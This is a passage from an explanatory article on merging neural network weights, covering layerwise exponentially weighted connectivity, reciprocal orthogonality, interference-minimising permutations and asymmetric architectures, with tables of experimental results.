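|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Midpoint | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

The midpoint computes 0.5|x|, so doubling its output gives |x|. It contains a weakened copy of each network. Averaging halves both the input and output weights of each copy, so each copy contributes a quarter of |x|. In the earlier two-unit example, A and B used the same units in opposite order, so their weights cancelled and the midpoint always output zero.

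In a deeper network, the signal halves again at every layer. Ito and colleagues call this pattern layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity (LEWC). Two networks have it if, for every layer ℓ and every mixing share λ,

z_ℓ(N(λ)) = (1 − λ)^ℓ · z_ℓ(A) + λ^ℓ · z_ℓ(B)

where z_ℓ stands for the activations of layer ℓ, or the scores in the last layer. At the midpoint, both factors are (½)^ℓ. A network with three hidden layers and an output layer therefore produces one sixteenth of the sum of its parents' scores, or one eighth of their average. Under LLFC, the property that matched networks have, the activations keep most of their strength.

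Since multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, the midpoint predicts the same labels as an ensemble that averages its parents' scores. Its loss can still be high because its scores are too small, but temperature calibration corrects this by enlarging them. In this four-layer network, the correct factor is 8.

Ito and colleagues chose the factor using 20% of the test images and measured the loss on the other 80%. The scores had to be scaled up, as LEWC predicts. The activations of the feedforward networks shrank exponentially with depth, but those of VGG-11 and ResNet-20 did not, presumably because batch normalization restored their size.

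Away from the midpoint, LEWC strongly favors the nearer endpoint. A quarter of the way from A to B, the four-layer network combines the scores of A and B in a ratio of 81 to 1, so it behaves almost exactly like A.

### Reciprocal orthogonality

LEWC follows from two conditions if the networks have no biases. One is weak additivity, the condition on ReLU that also helps to produce LLFC. The other is reciprocal orthogonality, which requires each network's weights to give zero when applied to the other network's activations:

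Wᴬzᴮ = 0 and Wᴮzᴬ = 0

Here zᴬ and zᴮ are the activations of a hidden layer, and Wᴬ and Wᴮ are the weights of the next layer. An averaged layer applies each network's weights to both its own activations and the other network's, which produces cross terms such as Wᴬzᴮ. In matched networks, commutativity makes the cross terms add up to the same total as the correct terms, so the result has full strength. Reciprocal orthogonality removes the cross terms, which leaves the right signal at half strength. The two conditions are incompatible in any useful network, because commutativity requires the networks to be similar, while reciprocal orthogonality requires them to be unrelated. For example, two identical networks satisfy commutativity but violate reciprocal orthogonality.

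Ito and colleagues tested reciprocal orthogonality by measuring how strongly network A's weights respond to network B's activations, relative to how strongly they respond to A's own. In every layer except the first, this ratio fell as the networks got wider. The first layer doesn't need the condition, because both networks receive the same image.

Their explanation is that the weights of wide networks have low rank relative to their width, so they respond to only a few directions. Suppose that A's weights respond to 50 directions and B's activations point in random directions. About 10% of the squared length of B's activations would fall within A's 50 directions in a layer of 512 units, but only 0.6% in a layer of 8,192 units.

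Low rank also helps with weak additivity. Most units in the very wide networks barely respond to any image, and the few strongly active units of A and B are rarely in the same positions. So at most positions at least one network's preactivation is close to zero, and ReLU causes little distortion. Weight matching has the opposite effect because it moves B's active units to the positions of A's.

Weight decay encourages low rank. When Ito and colleagues reduced its strength from 0.003 to 0.0001, the midpoints of wide VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks performed badly and both conditions failed, so width alone is not enough. They write in one sentence of the appendix that less weight decay gives smaller barriers, but these experiments contradict that. Training with Sophia, an optimizer that also uses the curvature of the loss, gave more accurate networks but larger barriers, except on MNIST. They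 did not adjust the weight decay or learning rate for Sophia.

Tolerance to weight changes doesn't seem enough to explain why wide networks can be averaged. Ito and colleagues moved trained networks in random directions, as far as the distance between A and B, and the accuracy of wide networks hardly changed. But a random change spreads over so many weights that it barely affects the activations, whereas A and B have clearly different activations. Tolerance also wouldn't explain why the midpoint's scores shrink and need calibration.

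### What theory says about adding two networks

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, proved that adding the weights of two networks trained on different tasks gives a network that does both tasks about as well as the originals, if the two tasks' inputs are nearly at right angles to each other.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear predictor, which scores an input by multiplying it by a list of weights. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, while weight decay shrinks the existing weights. After long training, little remains of the random starting weights, so the final weights are almost entirely a combination of training inputs. An input from the first task is nearly at right angles to all of the second task's inputs, so the second network's weights contribute almost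 nothing to that input's score.

The error from adding the weights has two parts. One comes from the starting weights and decays exponentially with training time. The other is proportional to the largest overlap between inputs from different tasks. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and deep networks without an activation function. For deep ReLU networks, it requires exactly orthogonal inputs and unlimited training time.

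This doesn't directly explain why Ito and colleagues' networks average well, because both networks in each pair learned from the same images, so their activations have to become unrelated inside the network. But Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also proved a result that supports part of the explanation. If a deep network without an activation function is trained with weight decay and settles at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, every hidden weight matrix has rank one.

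### Searching for orderings that keep the networks apart

The widths in the first table are impractical. In November 2026, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai showed that reordering units can produce the same effect in much narrower networks. Their method looks for the ordering in which the two networks interfere least, rather than placing similar units in the same position.

Suppose networks A and B each have four hidden units, and both use the first two to compute |x|, but in opposite order. Weight matching would swap B's two units, and the midpoint would compute |x|. The new method would move B's two units to the third and fourth positions, and the midpoint would compute 0.5|x|, which becomes |x| after rescaling.

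For each hidden layer, the method looks for the permutation P of B's units that minimizes

‖Wᴬ P zᴮ‖² + ‖Wᴮ Pᵀ zᴬ‖²

averaged over a sample of inputs. The first term measures how strongly A's next layer responds to B's activations, and the second measures the reverse. Reordering the next layer's units doesn't change either quantity, so the method can treat each layer separately, whereas weight matching has to go through the layers repeatedly. Each layer is still a quadratic assignment problem, so the researchers find an approximate solution with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. One version of the method uses the activations for about 500 unlabeled images. The other needs no data, because it replaces the activations with the weights that produce them.

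The table gives the test accuracy of the midpoint, averaged over three pairs. The feedforward networks have 512 units per hidden layer.

| Network | Task | Endpoints | No matching | Weight matching | Least interference, weights | Least interference, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Feedforward | Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
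| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| VGG-11, 2 times wider | CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider | CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% | 73.2% |

Weight matching did better only on MNIST. The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 is the most striking, because these networks have the standard width and the midpoint was slightly more accurate than the two networks being averaged. The midpoint's calibrated loss was also lower, 0.374 against 0.393, as expected of something that behaves like an ensemble. The ResNets still needed extra width, and the activation-based version was clearly better for them.

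### Merging networks trained on different data

Keeping networks apart has the further advantage that they don't need to have learned similar features. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai therefore tried their method on pairs that weight matching struggles to merge. Some paired a network for digits with one for clothing, and others paired networks for separate halves of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The weights of A and the reordered B can also be added instead of averaged. In the four-unit example, adding the weights of A and B gives a network that computes 2|x|, the sum of their outputs. Under reciprocal orthogonality and weak additivity, the same holds in deeper networks without biases, so the scores don't shrink and calibration is unnecessary. For pairs trained on the same data, the calibrated loss stayed low throughout the triangle with corners at A, the reordered B and their sum.

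The table gives the test loss on both tasks' test images together, without calibration. The methods in the first two columns average the weights.

| Networks | No matching | Weight matching | Least interference, weights | Least interference, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, digits and clothing | 1.863 | 1.540 | 1.215 | 1.193 |
| VGG-11, halves of CIFAR-10 | 1.246 | 1.464 | 0.857 | 0.798 |
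| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, halves of CIFAR-10 | 1.161 | 1.419 | 0.691 | 0.524 |

Weight matching gave lower accuracy than no matching in all three settings. The new activation-based method produced a merged ResNet with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two original networks. In the other two settings, it was slightly less accurate than the ensemble but much more accurate than the other merging methods.

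The test is easier than it sounds because the merged networks use the same outputs for both tasks. The first output of the merged CIFAR-10 network means "airplane" for images from one half and "dog" for images from the other, so the network never has to tell airplanes from dogs. The experiments show that two networks' computations can coexist in one set of weights, but the merged CIFAR-10 network is not a ten-class classifier. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

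### Making the units different before training

The order of a layer's units is arbitrary only because the architecture treats them all alike. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture to remove this symmetry.

Their more successful design, the W-asymmetric network, sets some of each unit's incoming weights to random constants that training never changes. The positions of these constants differ from unit to unit, but every network in the experiment uses the same positions and constants. The constants are much larger than ordinary weights. In one example, their standard deviation was 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights.

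The other design, the σ-asymmetric network, replaces ReLU, which acts on each unit separately, with an activation function that multiplies each unit by a gate. The gate depends on a fixed random mixture of all the units in the layer, so moving a unit to another position changes what the network computes.

The researchers trained at least five pairs of each kind and measured the test loss at the midpoint, without reordering the units of any asymmetric pair. Weight matching, in the second column, is one of Ainsworth and colleagues' methods and applies to standard networks.

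| Network | Standard | Standard, matched | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, research papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

W-asymmetric networks had lower barriers than matched standard networks in every row, although the barrier for the narrower ResNet was still large. Matching may have done worse because it missed the best ordering of the units, or because W-asymmetric networks also lack other symmetries, such as rescaling. The trained W-asymmetric networks were often about as far apart as standard ones, so distance doesn't explain the lower barriers here either.

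Asymmetric networks can take longer to train, especially when they differ a lot from standard ones. The method also works only if people agree on the same fixed constants before training, so it can't be used to merge networks that were already trained without them.

### When the data hide the difference

Lim and colleagues proved that giving each unit a different set of weights fixed at zero is enough to remove the reordering symmetry. But in the experiments of Bürgin and colleagues, described earlier, only large constants lowered the barrier. They explain the difference by what they call neuron identifiability, where training assigns the same features to the same units whatever the seed.

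The theory measures how large a unit's trainable weights must be to compute a given feature. Weight decay and gradient descent both favor small weights, so training tends to assign features to units in whichever way needs the smallest weights overall. If every assignment needs about equally large weights, the assignment depends on the random seed.

The inputs that the network actually receives determine how much the assignments differ. Bürgin and colleagues give an example in which the data consist of two signals, s and t, spread over four inputs:

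(s, εs, t, εt)

Unit 1 is connected only to the first and last inputs, and unit 2 only to the middle two. If ε is 0.1, unit 1 can read s with a weight of 1, but it needs a weight of 10 to read t from the faint copy in the last input. Unit 2 needs a weight of 1 for t and 10 for s. Training will therefore tend to give s to unit 1 and t to unit 2. If ε is 1, each signal appears twice at full strength, and either unit can read either signal with a weight of 1, so their different connections no longer favor either assignment.

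Real images resemble the second case because neighboring pixels are similar, so a unit that can't read one pixel can get almost the same information from the next. An experiment tested this with inputs of 20 numbers built from two random signals, each copied into one to ten positions. Networks with some weights fixed at zero could be averaged without matching when there were few copies, but there was a high barrier between them when there were many.

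Large constants are harder to mask because each unit computes a feature from them without any trained weights. To take over another unit's role, a unit would need trained weights large enough to cancel its own constants and reproduce the effect of the other unit's. But the differences between units can also be masked if the inputs vary in only a few directions. According to the theory, the smallest difference between any two of m units, measured on data that vary in k directions, is at least of the order of √k · m^(−2/k). The table compares this value for 64 units with the training accuracy lost at the midpoints in an experiment with two pairs of networks for each k.

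| Directions in the data (k) | √k · 64^(−2/k) | Accuracy lost at the midpoint (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

This also suggests why Lim and colleagues got poor results when they fixed only the biases. Each unit has only one bias, so the units differ in only one direction, and in a wide layer many end up nearly the same.

Large constants also keep ReLU from distorting the average. If a unit's fixed part outweighs its trained part in both networks, the unit is active for mostly the same inputs in both, so the interpolated layer's activations stay close to a weighted average of the two networks' activations.

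Larger constants make networks easier to average but limit the features they can learn, because a unit that has to stay close to its fixed random feature can't move far towards a more useful one. Bürgin and colleagues proved that when the constants dominate, an asymmetric ReLU network with one hidden layer can't approximate certain functions well.
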